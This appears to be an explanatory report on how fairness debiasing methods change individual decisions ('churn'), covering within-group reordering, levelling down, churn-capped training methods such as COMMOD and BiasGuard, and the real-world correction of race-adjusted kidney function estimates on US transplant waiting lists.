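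| Students | 0.22 (0.25, 0.22) | 0.89 (0.89, 0.89) | 0.52 (0.73, 0.68) | 0.78 (0.84, 0.79) |

The within-group values matter more than the overall ones, since debiasing is supposed to change the order between groups. Adversarial debiasing on COMPAS came close to the ideal, because it moved the groups relative to each other but switched the order of only about 3% of the pairs within each group. This fits the earlier estimate that it caused few offsetting flips on this dataset.

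LFR on Adult did nearly the reverse. Within each sex, the new order was almost unrelated to the old one, although there was no reason to change it. The overall value of 0.32 must therefore come from pairs of one man and one woman, so LFR kept much of the order between men and women. It still met demographic parity almost exactly, because it accepted only 0.5% of people.

This is weak evidence of how well LFR can perform, because Goethals and colleagues used every method's default settings. Krco and colleagues tuned LFR and got a usable model on the same dataset. MFC's result on the law school data also looks like a technical fault, with the scores probably assigned to the wrong class. Its AUC there was 0.122, and reversing the scores would raise that to 0.878, almost the same as the old model's 0.882.

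Some of the reordering is also retraining noise, which the study doesn't control for separately. On the Dutch dataset, however, noise probably explains little of the reordering by other methods, because DIR also required training a new network and at least 99% of pairs kept their order.

Reordering and churn can differ widely because tau averages over everyone, while decisions depend only on the order around the threshold. In the lender's example, the men's offsetting flips reverse 16 × 64 = 1,024 of 179,700 pairs. If no other pair switched, tau among men would be 0.99, even though 32 men's flips did not improve parity.

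Post-processing methods all score exactly 1, because they leave the old model's scores unchanged. That value is a fair description of ROC and separate thresholds, but it is misleading for the version of equalized-odds post-processing that Goethals and colleagues tested, because the decisions no longer follow the ranking of scores. That method calculates how many decisions to flip in each group and then picks the people at random, regardless of score. A man far above the threshold is as likely to lose his loan as one who barely reached it, and he can lose it while men with much lower scores keep theirs.

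### When a new order is justified

Goethals and colleagues also prove when reordering within a group can be justified. They distinguish each person's *fair probability* of a favourable outcome, which nobody observes, from the old model's score, which may reflect biased data.

In their example, a model predicts whether someone has a high income. Men and women with the same education are equally capable, but bias has lowered women's incomes by 10%. The old model learns this from the data, so it gives a woman 90% of the score it gives a man with the same education. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, a man needs a fair probability above 0.50, while a woman needs one above 0.50 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

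Lowering the women's threshold to 0.45 solves the problem completely, because everyone then needs a fair probability above 0.50. Only decisions about women who score between 0.45 and 0.50 change, and the ranking among women stays the same.

The theorem generalises this. It concerns the best possible fair decisions, meaning those that can't accept more of the truly qualified people without also accepting more of the unqualified. Separate thresholds on the old scores can produce all of these decisions if and only if the following holds for any two people, *x* and *x*′, in the same group:

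if fair probability(*x*) < fair probability(*x*′), then old score(*x*) < old score(*x*′)

In other words, the old model may score a whole group too low, but it must rank the group's members correctly.

If the old score ranks people within a group in the same order as their fair probabilities, every cut-off in fair probability corresponds to some cut-off in the old score, so a threshold on the old score is enough. If the order differs, some people have higher fair probabilities but lower old scores than others in their group. A cut-off in fair probability between these two sets accepts the first and refuses the second, but any threshold on the old score that accepts the first set also accepts the second.

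Suppose an employer's old model scores women who have taken a career break too low. Anna took one and scores 0.42, although her fair probability is 0.60. Beth took none and scores 0.50, which is also her fair probability. Lowering the threshold for women will always select Beth before Anna, so only a model that ranks Anna above Beth can correct the error.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the old model has extracted everything it can from the data, so that any wrong score is due to bias. Real models also make errors unrelated to bias, and retraining with better data or a better method can correct some of them. Goethals and colleagues allow for this. If there is no bias within groups, they recommend retraining methods only if these improve the ranking within each group, and separate thresholds otherwise. On Adult, adversarial debiasing improved the ranking in both groups, raising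 AUC from 0.81 to 0.83 among women and from 0.83 to 0.84 among men. On COMPAS, AUC fell slightly in both groups.

That test relies on the recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Goethals and colleagues therefore accept that a ranking that looks worse may be right when there is bias within a group. They also accept retraining methods where the law forbids separate thresholds or the organisation doesn't know which group people belong to.

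Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, reach a similar condition by moral argument. They defend separate thresholds where bias has lowered the scores of everyone in a group by roughly the same amount, because a single threshold would hold that group to a higher standard. They reject separate thresholds where doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group and the data contain too little evidence to identify who has it. Lowering the threshold for that group would give more people a treatment with severe side effects without reliably reaching those who need it.

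Observed data alone can't show what caused an inequality. An employer would need outside evidence, such as new ratings of a sample of old applications from reviewers who can't see the applicant's sex or the original decision. If the new ratings differ from the old scores by about the same amount for all women, separate thresholds for women and men are enough. If women with career breaks gain much more than other women, the old scores ranked the women in the wrong order.

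### Whether fewer changes are better

Low churn keeps more of the decisions that experts may already have validated. Weerts and colleagues also appeal to consistency, the idea that a decision-maker should give a single, predictable and correct judgement in each case. People find it harder to accept a coin toss as the stakes rise, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the result. A coin toss is easier to defend when nobody can tell which of two candidates is better, but the equalized-odds method described above also flips decisions for people whom the old model scored as clear cases.

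*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) describes how unpredictable decisions harm the people affected. A job applicant who can't foresee the outcome doesn't know which vacancies are worth applying for. An employer might tell her that more experience would help, then update its model, and by the time she reapplies, the new model may favour a further degree instead.

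They argue that such arbitrariness can amount to discrimination under Canadian law. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's test, the question is whether a person has a protected characteristic and suffered an adverse impact in which that characteristic was a factor. If an employer's choice of model affects minority applicants' results more than majority applicants' results, minority applicants bear an extra burden even when both groups have the same acceptance rate. The employer could still try to justify it. This is a legal argument and not a court's ruling, but the researchers did find unequal arbitrariness when they trained sets of 20 similarly good models on data about 2,779 applications to Canadian companies. Predictions for women varied more than predictions for men.

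These arguments support low churn only up to a point, because churn is a poor measure of arbitrariness. A method can change very few decisions and still pick the people affected at random. If a method corrects an identifiable mistake, such as how the model treated career breaks, it can change many decisions and the organisation can still explain each change.

The main argument against aiming for low churn is that it treats the old decisions as the standard, so any errors in them tend to be preserved. If the lender wants to accept 120 women instead of 40, at least 80 decisions must flip. If the old model ranked the women correctly, the right correction is to accept the next 80 in its ranking. But if it undervalued women with career breaks, 10 of the 40 it accepted might not belong among the best 120. The right correction would then accept 90 more women and refuse those 10, for a total of 100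 flips, 20 of which are offsetting.

An auditor who looked only at churn would prefer the solution with 80 flips, even though it accepts at least 10 women ahead of better-qualified ones. A count of exactly 80 doesn't prove that a model is right either. If all 40 women deserved their loans but the old model misranked the other 360, the correct solution would also take 80 flips, but some of them would be for different women.

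Low churn is therefore a reasonable default when there is good evidence that the old model ranked people correctly within each group, and the organisation should then ask for a reason for every offsetting flip. If there is evidence of bias within a group, the organisation should expect such flips, and a debiased model that produces none has probably left the bias in place.

### Levelling down

Even when a group is perfectly ranked, the organisation must still decide which direction the flips should take. It can reach parity by helping the disadvantaged group or by making the favoured group worse off, which is known as *levelling down*. Opponents of egalitarianism had long argued that equality can't be valuable in itself if it can be achieved by harming some people and helping nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the "Levelling Down Objection", as Temkin notes in *Egalitarianism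 Defended*.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the objection to debiasing. They argue that many fairness methods make every group worse off, or bring better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. In one of their examples, a cancer screening system that misses more cancers in one group can equalise the miss rates by missing more in the other. Standard methods allow this because they select the most accurate model with equal rates, whether or not it helps the group that was worse off.

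ROC clearly levelled down on the Adult dataset in the experiment by Krco and colleagues, where it cut men's acceptance rate by two thirds and left women's unchanged. But ROC doesn't always have this effect. When Goethals and colleagues used a different implementation on the same dataset, the share of people accepted rose from 25% to 39%. An organisation can't tell from a method's name whether it will level down, so it has to check each group's acceptance rate.

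Minimising churn can make the problem worse. In the version of the lender's example with 400 men and 600 women, reaching parity with the fewest flips means refusing 80 more men, which helps no women. Accepting more women instead would take 120 flips.

A lender could avoid this by giving a lost loan more weight than a gained one. In this example, accepting the 120 women has the lower weighted total once a downward flip counts more than 1.5 times as much as an upward flip, since 80 × 1.5 = 120. In general, the weight must exceed the size of the disadvantaged group divided by the size of the favoured group. However, an upward flip isn't always a benefit. Weerts and colleagues point out that a loan harms an applicant who goes on to default.

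*Pluralist egalitarians* reply to the levelling-down objection that equality is one value among others, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still worse overall. This answers the philosophical objection but gives an organisation no reason to level down when other values count heavily against it. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that how far egalitarian principles apply depends on why a particular inequality is bad. If unequal refusals are bad because they stigmatise women, equal refusals might help women even when no more of them get a loan. Checking whether they do requires evidence other than acceptance rates. Other defenders of equality reply that an organisation owes it to the people it judges, whether or not anyone ends up better off.

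Weerts and colleagues give a more practical reply: when the number of places is fixed, a place that one person loses goes to someone else. An employer with ten interview slots who turns down a man can invite a woman, who benefits even if the method was only meant to equalise rates. The objection is therefore weak for jobs and university places, as long as the organisation fills them all. It is much stronger in medicine, where missing one patient's cancer doesn't help another patient, and for a lender without a fixed budget.

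Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with minimum rates that every group must reach. Among the lender's original 1,000 applicants, the old model accepted 58% of the men who would repay and 15% of the women who would. If the minimum were 50%, the lender would have to approve 70 more of the 200 women who would repay, and refusing men would not help it meet that minimum. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and groups' rates can still differ once they all meet it. Here, men who would repay would still be 8 percentage points more likely to get a loan than women who would.

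## Choosing a method that limits the changes

An organisation that wants to keep most of its old decisions can make low churn a requirement of debiasing, instead of counting the flips afterwards. Di Gennaro and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem. The debiased model *g* should have

the lowest error, subject to fairness(*g*) ≥ target and churn ≤ *p*

where *p* is the largest share of decisions that may flip. (Their printed formula minimises accuracy, an obvious slip.) If *p* is 0, the debiased model has to repeat every old decision, so the problem has a solution only if the old model already meets the target. If *p* is 1, the cap has no effect and the task is ordinary debiasing.

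Between these extremes, a solution exists only if the cap is at least as high as the minimum churn. The lender with 600 male and 400 female applicants can't reach parity with a cap below 8%, or below 9.6% if it has to keep its total at 220 loans. Above that minimum, raising the cap can't increase the error, because every model that satisfies a strict cap also satisfies a looser one.

A cap doesn't minimise the number of flips, however. If the lender sets *p* at 15% and the most accurate fair model flips 15% of decisions, the method will choose that model even if another fair model would flip fewer. A lender that wants as few flips as possible should minimise churn instead and limit the error.

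### Training with a cap on churn

Goh and colleagues at Google introduced the idea of capping churn during training in 2016, for linear models. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) extended it to neural networks and other non-linear models. Like demographic parity, churn depends only on acceptance rates, here the new model's rates among people the old model accepted and among those it refused. One training procedure can therefore handle both a fairness target and a churn cap, and the lender can enforce both on unlabelled applications.

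Counts of flips are hard to train on because a tiny adjustment to a model usually flips no decisions, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust. Cotter and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the count to adjust the model, and the true count to decide how heavily to weight each constraint. Their guarantee applies to a random mixture of models, as in EGR. The mixture has at most one more model than there are constraints, so with one fairness constraint and one churn cap it has up to three. They also tested single models, which have no such guarantee but often did about as well.

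One argument for using constraints rather than penalties is that a constraint keeps its meaning. A churn cap of 10% is still 10% after a lender adds a fairness target, whereas the effect of a penalty weight depends on all the other weights.

Their framework also allows more selective limits:

- A cap on *loss-only churn* counts only flips of decisions that were correct. This leaves the model free to fix errors, but it needs recorded outcomes and trusts them.
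- Separate caps can protect some applicants more tightly than others.
- *No lost benefits* requires the new model to accept each group at least as often as the old one did.

The last of these prevents levelling down. It also conflicts with a fixed budget. If the lender must accept at least 180 men and at least 40 women but has only 220 loans, neither group's acceptance rate can change.

Cotter and colleagues tested fairness targets and churn caps on separate datasets, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy a model loses when it has to meet both. A model can also meet a fairness constraint or a churn cap on its training data and still miss it on new data. In their COMPAS experiment, one version of the model met its fairness constraints exactly on the training data but missed them by 8 percentage points on 612 validation cases and by 1.5 points on 1,225 test cases.

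### Putting a price on each flip

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, December 2025) presents a general method that adjusts an existing model's estimates without retraining it. The method handles constraints on churn, demographic parity, equalized odds and abstention, in any combination that can be met together.

The best rule turns out to be simple. Each constraint gets a price, and the system picks the decision with the lowest total of expected error and prices. Suppose wrong acceptances and wrong refusals count equally, so that without constraints the lender would accept everyone whose estimated probability of repaying exceeds 50%. If the price on the gap between groups is 0.10 and the price on a flip is also 0.10, the cut-offs become:

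| | Old model accepted | Old model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 60% |
| Women | 37.5% | 47.5% |

The penalty on the gap lowers the cut-off by 7.5 points for women and raises it by 5 points for men. Women's cut-off moves further because they are the smaller group, so each extra acceptance changes their acceptance rate more. The penalty on flips then lowers the cut-off by 5 points for anyone the old model accepted and raises it by 5 points for anyone it refused. If the old model accepted exactly those above 50%, only women between 47.5% and 50% have their decisions flipped. Without the penalty on flips, women between 42.5% and 50% would gain a loan and men between 50% and 55% would lose one.

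The lender sets the fairness target and the churn cap, and the algorithm searches for weights that satisfy both. If the lender can't use an applicant's sex at decision time, the method instead uses the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman. An applicant with an estimated probability of 70% would get half of the 7.5-point reduction.

To make the calculation tractable, the method randomises decisions near a cut-off, and a setting called β controls how much. With two possible decisions and β at 100, the randomisation lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, but someone one point above her cut-off would still be refused about 12% of the time. The guarantees depend on how accurate the probability estimates are, and they require that some rule can satisfy all the constraints with some margin.

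### Matching the groups' scores

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) uses it to give every group the same distribution of scores, which produces demographic parity at any threshold.

In practice, this means matching ranks. A woman who scores higher than 80% of women gets the score at the 80th percentile of a distribution common to all groups. People keep their order within each group, so one member doesn't gain a favorable decision while another loses one, except where rounding creates ties.

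The common distribution that requires the least total movement is called the *Wasserstein-1 barycenter*. Jiang and colleagues prove that moving every group to it gives the fewest expected flips, averaged over all possible thresholds. A lender uses only one threshold, but with two groups the result also holds at each threshold. The common acceptance rate that causes the fewest flips is the larger group's, because then only the smaller group's decisions change. The barycenter is therefore the larger group's distribution.

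In the lender example, the method leaves men's scores unchanged and maps women's scores onto the men's distribution. The old model accepted the top 30% of men, so the new one accepts the top 30% of both groups. As a result, 80 women go from rejected to accepted and no one goes from accepted to rejected, which is the minimum churn. If women were the larger group, the method would level down by lowering men's scores to match the women's distribution.

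Jiang and colleagues also tested a simpler version that moves each group to the distribution of the whole population. This would affect the lender differently. Both groups would be accepted at the overall rate of 22%, so 48 more women and 48 fewer men would get loans. The total would stay at 220 loans, and the 96 flips are again the minimum, this time for a fixed total.

The choice of distance also matters. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) restates the result and describes a version that minimises squared movements. That version avoids large changes to any one score, but the proof about the fewest flips doesn't apply to it.

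The published results don't include flip counts, but the error rates set a lower limit on them. On data about crime in American communities, matching score distributions across the groups raised the error from 11.6% to 32.1%, so at least 20.5% of predictions must have flipped. The dataset had fewer than 2,000 communities divided among eight groups, which leaves little data for estimating each group's distribution.

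### How COMMOD edits the old model

Matching ranks requires each applicant's group at decision time. COMMOD, the method that Di Gennaro and colleagues published in 2025, needs it only in training. COMMOD keeps the old model and learns a correction in five steps:

1. Take the old model's probability *f*(*x*) and convert it to a logit, ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)). The logit is negative below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and positive above it.
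2. Multiply the logit by a learned ratio *r*(*x*) and convert the result back to a probability.
3. Train an adversary to guess the protected attribute from the new logit, and reward the correction when the adversary fails.
4. Charge a penalty of (*r* − 1)² for each case, so that scores stay where they are unless there is a reason to move them.
5. Build *r* from a few readable combinations of features, called *concepts*.

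With a threshold of 0.5, a decision flips exactly when *r* is negative, because only a negative ratio changes the sign of the logit. For example, a refused applicant with an old score of 0.40 has a logit of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.405. If *r* is −0.5, her new logit is 0.203, which gives a score of 0.55, and she gets the loan. The penalty is (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25. The table compares her with an applicant whose old score was 0.05.

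| Ratio *r* | New score if the old one was 0.40 | New score if the old one was 0.05 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| −0.1 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 1.21 |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 2.25 |

The penalty also limits churn. Every flipped decision has a negative *r* and therefore a penalty above 1, and all other decisions have a penalty of at least 0. The average penalty is therefore an upper bound on churn. If it is 0.08, fewer than 8% of the decisions averaged have flipped. The bound can be loose. If *r* is 0.5 for everyone, the average penalty is 0.25 even though no decisions have flipped.

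But the penalty does not distinguish between confident and doubtful decisions. Flipping the applicant at 0.05 adds no more to the penalty than flipping the one at 0.40, although the old model's prediction was far more confident for the first applicant. If both have a ratio of −0.5, the first applicant even ends up ranked above the second, because a negative ratio reverses the order of people who share it. The accuracy term in the objective provides some protection against flipping confident decisions. If both applicants would default, raising a score from 0.05 to 0.50 adds 0.64 to the training loss, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.50 adds only 0.18.

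The rule about negative ratios fails at thresholds other than 0.5. If the lender requires a score of 0.60, an applicant who scored 0.70 and gets a ratio of 0.3 drops to 0.56 and loses her loan, although *r* is positive. To restore the rule, the lender would have to measure logits from its own threshold.

In the readable part, each concept is a weighted sum of features, such as age and number of previous offences, and *r* is a weighted sum of the concepts. Training pushes most weights to zero and discourages concepts that duplicate each other, so a reviewer can see which features make a flip more likely. But because *r* is a linear formula, it flips everyone on one side of a boundary, whether the old model accepted or refused them, so it can produce offsetting flips.

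COMMOD also uses penalty weights rather than a hard cap on churn. A lender that wants churn below 10% has to train the model with several combinations of weights and measure the churn from each.

### How well COMMOD works

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested COMMOD on the Law School and COMPAS datasets, with race as the protected attribute and logistic regression as the old model. They compared it with adversarial debiasing and with two post-processing methods that also work without the protected attribute at decision time. These are FRAPPÉ, which adds a learned correction to the old model's output, and linear post-processing (LPP).

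COMMOD flipped the fewest predictions when methods were compared at similar levels of accuracy and fairness. On the Law School data, this was still true when the researchers changed the cutoffs between those levels. COMMOD was about as accurate and fair as adversarial debiasing. On the same measures, it did better than LPP on Law School and better than FRAPPÉ on COMPAS, and it roughly matched LPP on COMPAS and FRAPPÉ on Law School.

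COMMOD's flips were also easier to describe. A small decision tree predicted them more accurately than it predicted the flips made by FRAPPÉ or adversarial debiasing, at every tree depth tested. Explaining FRAPPÉ afterwards worked poorly, because replacing its correction with a readable tree made the model much less fair.

The one example with exact figures is less encouraging. On COMPAS, COMMOD raised the p%-rule from 60% to 78%, still short of the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. (The appendix gives the starting p%-rule as 63%.) Churn was 8%, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. For accuracy to fall by 4 points, about 6 points of the churn must have been new errors and 2 points corrections. About a quarter of the flips therefore corrected an error, while random flips would have done so about a third of the time. COMMOD's concepts were easy to interpret, though. One associated flips with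 older people, and the other made flips less likely for a particular category of crime.

The evidence is also thin because it comes from two small datasets and one simple type of old model. Most of the results appear only as plots, so readers can't tell how many flips COMMOD prevented. The researchers also compared many settings by their test results. An organisation would have to choose its settings on separate data, and might get worse results.

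COMMOD is based on RBMD, a method that Di Gennaro and colleagues presented in 2024 with the same ratio and penalty but no concepts. Raising the weight on the penalty moved the ratios closer to 1, as intended. Most of the flips on the Law School data were upward. RBMD used a neural network for the ratio, but replacing it with a linear formula hardly changed the accuracy and fairness, which is why COMMOD could be linear.

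### Acting only where the protected attribute matters

*BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) limits churn by leaving most decisions unchanged. It switches each new applicant's protected attribute and runs the model again. The original decision stands unless the switch changes the model's decision. In that case, the system finds similar synthetic applicants from the other group and averages their scores with the applicant's own.

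Suppose a woman scores 0.45 but would score 0.55 as a man. If similar synthetic men score 0.60 on average, her final score is (0.45 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.525, and she is accepted.

The table shows the number of flips, with the gap in parentheses. The gap is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Old model's gap | BiasGuard | TO | ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
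| Law School | (3.3) | 77 (2.0) | 775 (2.9) | 265 (4.5) |
| Surgery | (7.2) | 237 (3.9) | 1,192 (8.3) | 588 (7.1) |
| Recruitment | (8.1) | 55 (6.4) | 263 (7.9) | 151 (6.8) |
| Adult | (5.7) | 173 (5.1) | 801 (14.1) | 87 (7.5) |
| COMPAS | (13.5) | 238 (8.8) | 375 (4.4) | 869 (13.6) |

On Law School, BiasGuard flipped a tenth as many predictions as TO and left a smaller gap. ROC flipped fewer on Adult but widened the gap. TO was clearly fairer only on COMPAS, where its 375 flips closed about 9 points of the gap and BiasGuard's 238 closed about 5. BiasGuard's lower churn on that dataset therefore partly reflects a smaller correction. The comparison also puts ROC at a disadvantage, because its standard form aims at demographic parity.

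BiasGuard works only if the model takes the protected attribute as an input, a serious restriction that its low flip counts can hide. If a lender has already removed sex from its model, switching an applicant's sex doesn't change the prediction, so BiasGuard never acts, even if the model disadvantages women through other features. BiasGuard also took 11 to 31 times as long as the old model to make predictions, though this was still a small fraction of a second per case.

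### When the gap is already small

Sometimes it is better to leave the model unchanged. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's version of TO in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending, with up to three types of model in each. The study measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions.

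| Gap before debiasing | Models tested | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the failures among models with large gaps came from how the gap was measured. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups this small set the highest or lowest rate. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed for 13 of the 14 models. The exception was a random forest that had nearly memorised its training data, so thresholds chosen on that data failed on new cases. With thresholds chosen on separate data, its gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3.

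Debiasing widened the gap in three of the four cases where it was small to begin with, but this is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. Two of the three cases came from the same farm-loan data, where the gap rose from 0.5 to 1.6 points for one model and from 0.9 to 3.1 for the other. In the third case, it rose by only 0.1 points.

The number of predictions flipped to make these small changes is more alarming. In data from the lending platform Lending Club, about 20% of borrowers defaulted. One model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before debiasing and about 40% afterwards, in every income group. At least 36% of predictions must have flipped to narrow the gap from 2.4 points to 1.8. Closing the gap completely would have required flipping at most 1.2%, half the starting gap.

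Narla points out that more than fairness changed. The old model used the standard threshold, while TO chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for people who default and the accuracy for people who repay. When defaults are rare, maximising balanced accuracy tends to produce more predictions of default. An organisation should therefore keep the original objective when it debiases, or first measure how many decisions the new objective changes without any fairness constraint. Even a 10% cap on churn would have ruled out the Lending Club model.

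### Matching the method to the situation

If a gap needs correcting, the choice of method depends mainly on whether the organisation is allowed to use the protected attribute when making decisions and whether it trusts the old model's ranking within each group.

| | Trusted ranking | Doubtful ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **May use the attribute** | Separate thresholds or matched scores | Retraining with a fairness target and a churn cap |
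| **May not use it** | COMMOD, FRAPPÉ or LPP, with a check on the order within groups | The same retraining, without the attribute as an input |

If the lender is allowed to use sex and trusts the model's ranking, separate thresholds for men and women can achieve demographic parity with the minimum churn, apart from rounding. Matching the two groups' whole score distributions helps only if the lender also uses the scores for other purposes, such as setting interest rates, or expects to move its threshold.

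Giving up the attribute can greatly reduce accuracy. On Adult, Jiang and colleagues compared matched scores with a version that uses race and sex only in training. Both came close to parity, but the error was 17.4% with the attributes and 23.0% without them, barely better than the roughly 24% error from refusing everyone. Di Gennaro and colleagues also found that methods with access to race at decision time generally beat those without it on accuracy and fairness.

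If the ranking may be wrong, the lender needs better data or outcomes to retrain on, and a cap loose enough to allow the offsetting flips that correct the ranking. Chzhen and colleagues' rule can also correct the ranking if the lender supplies new probability estimates.

Most methods can change the total number of acceptances, so the lender has to decide separately what that number should be. A lender that can make only 220 loans should add that total as a constraint or use thresholds that preserve it. A lender that can make more could instead require no lost benefits, so that parity comes from accepting more women.

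It can then choose the cap by testing several values. Suppose the lender with 220 loans trains models with caps of 10%, 12%, 15% and 20%, and their error rates are 24%, 22%, 21.8% and 21.8%. Raising the cap from 10% to 12% flips up to 20 more decisions per 1,000 and prevents 20 errors, which is worthwhile if the recorded outcomes are reliable. Raising it to 15% could flip another 30 decisions and prevent only two more errors.

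Because of sampling error, a model that changes the decision on 12% of 1,000 test applications could easily change a larger share once deployed. If 12% is a firm limit, the lender needs a larger test sample or a lower cap in training.

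## Changed decisions when systems in real use were corrected

Some corrections have changed decisions about real people, unlike the experiments on public datasets. The American transplant system dropped race from its estimates of kidney function, then restored waiting time that thousands of Black patients had lost. Medical societies endorsed a lung-function equation that omits race, a change that could reclassify millions of people. Amsterdam tried to debias a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, but scrapped it after a pilot.

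The kidney and lung tools are clinical formulas, unlike the trained classifiers in the earlier experiments. The same measurements always give the same result, so there is no retraining noise. The kidney figures are counts of people whose records actually changed, while the lung figures are projections of what would happen if everyone switched to the new equation.

### How the kidney formula cost patients time

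Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A lower estimate (estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR) means worse function. In 1999, researchers changed the equation to adjust Black patients' results. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the change relied on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about differences in creatinine. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, reports that the adjustment inflated Black patients' estimates by around 16% to 21%.

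The size of that error matters because an eGFR threshold can determine when a patient's waiting time starts. For adults, waiting time starts on the day they are on the transplant list with an eGFR of 20 or less, or on the day they started regular dialysis, whichever is earlier (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*).

Suppose a Black patient on the list has an eGFR of 18 without the race adjustment. Adding 16% gives 20.9, so she doesn't qualify, although a white patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine does. Her unadjusted estimate has to fall to about 17.2 before she qualifies, or to 16.5 if the adjustment is 21%. If her estimate falls by 2 points a year, she loses 1.4 to 1.7 years of waiting time.

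The usual churn calculation would miss most of this loss because it compares only today's decisions. By the time her unadjusted estimate is 15, she qualifies under both formulas, so her decision doesn't change. But her place on the list still depends on her recorded qualifying date, which is incorrect.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned the race adjustment on 27 July 2022. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that programs could use any formula without a race variable. The makeup of the waiting list hardly changed in the first year. Black patients' share of new registrations rose from 29.4% to 30.1%, and the share of those patients who joined before starting dialysis rose from 26.3% to 28.4%. The ban covered only new calculations,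 and everyone already on the list kept their old dates.

### Giving the time back

A second policy took effect on 5 January 2023. It required every kidney transplant program to search its list for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without the race adjustment, and to apply to OPTN to correct their dates. Programs had a year to finish and had to confirm in writing that they had done so.

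Howell counted the corrections made in the first six months in a 2023 report, and those made in the first year in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (2024). Khazanchi and colleagues followed the policy until June 2025 in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, which The Philadelphia Inquirer covered.

| | By 5 July 2023 | By 3 January 2024 | By June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 6,103 corrections | 13,528 patients | More than 21,000 patients |
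| Median time gained | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Corrected patients who then received a kidney | 506 | 2,867 | 7,484 |
| Programs that had confirmed completion | 12 of 232 | All 230 | – |

The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, so a gain of 1.7 years is large. A quarter of the registrations corrected by January 2024 gained 2.9 years or more, and one gained 21 years.

Many of the patients who received the 7,484 transplants would have received a kidney without the policy, so the change in the transplant rate is a better measure of its effect. Khazanchi and colleagues studied this change in data on 181,314 transplant candidates, according to HealthDay (2026). The rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings right after the policy began, then levelled off. The study compared rates before and after the policy and was not randomised, so other changes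 at the same time may have contributed.

The rate for other patients did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. But a stable rate doesn't mean that nobody lost a place, because one person can move up a waiting list only if someone else moves down.

A growing supply of kidneys can hide this effect. American hospitals performed 26,835 kidney transplants in the year from July 2022, 2,400 more than in the year before. Other patients could keep the same transplant rate and still receive fewer kidneys than they would have without the correction. The policy may still have been fair to them, since they held their earlier places on the waiting list only because the old formula ranked Black patients too low.

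### People the correction did not reach

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. CU Anschutz reports a similar figure, 32% of Black candidates' listings, from a study of the policy's first year. Some of the others had lost no time. For example, a patient whose kidney disease was diagnosed only when the kidneys failed had no earlier eGFR result for the formula to distort.

Others had lost time but couldn't prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined what happened to 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital:

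| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Of the 213 patients who were still waiting, only about half received extra time, and the rest did not because their records were missing. The tests could be years old and from a different health system. Khazanchi suggested that some transplant centres had more resources than others to look for them. If so, a patient's correction depended partly on where she was registered.

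The policy also didn't cover people who never reached the list. The old formula could delay a diagnosis or a referral to a specialist, and some patients died or became too ill for a transplant in the meantime. Jazmin Evans, a patient featured in The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), said that some people will probably never know this happened to them.

The formula continued to affect candidates after OPTN banned it. About 31% of the registrations corrected by January 2024 belonged to people who had joined the list in 2023, after the ban. An old test result could still have delayed the date from which their waiting time counted. Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* that programs therefore have to keep checking every new candidate.

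By 2025, every program had confirmed that it had completed the first round of checks, but OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee wanted clearer rules for these checks. The committee proposed that programs tell each candidate whether they had found supporting records and whether they had applied for a correction. It also wanted them to inform everyone who had registered since 4 January 2024. Several groups of transplant professionals objected that this would take staff away from other work. The committee kept the requirement but proposed giving programs a year to comply.

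### What reopening would mean for a lender

Research on churn usually covers people who will get a different decision after the switch to a debiased model. The kidney case also involved people whom the old model had already judged. An organisation can run the debiased model on its old files to look for people whose decisions would have been different.

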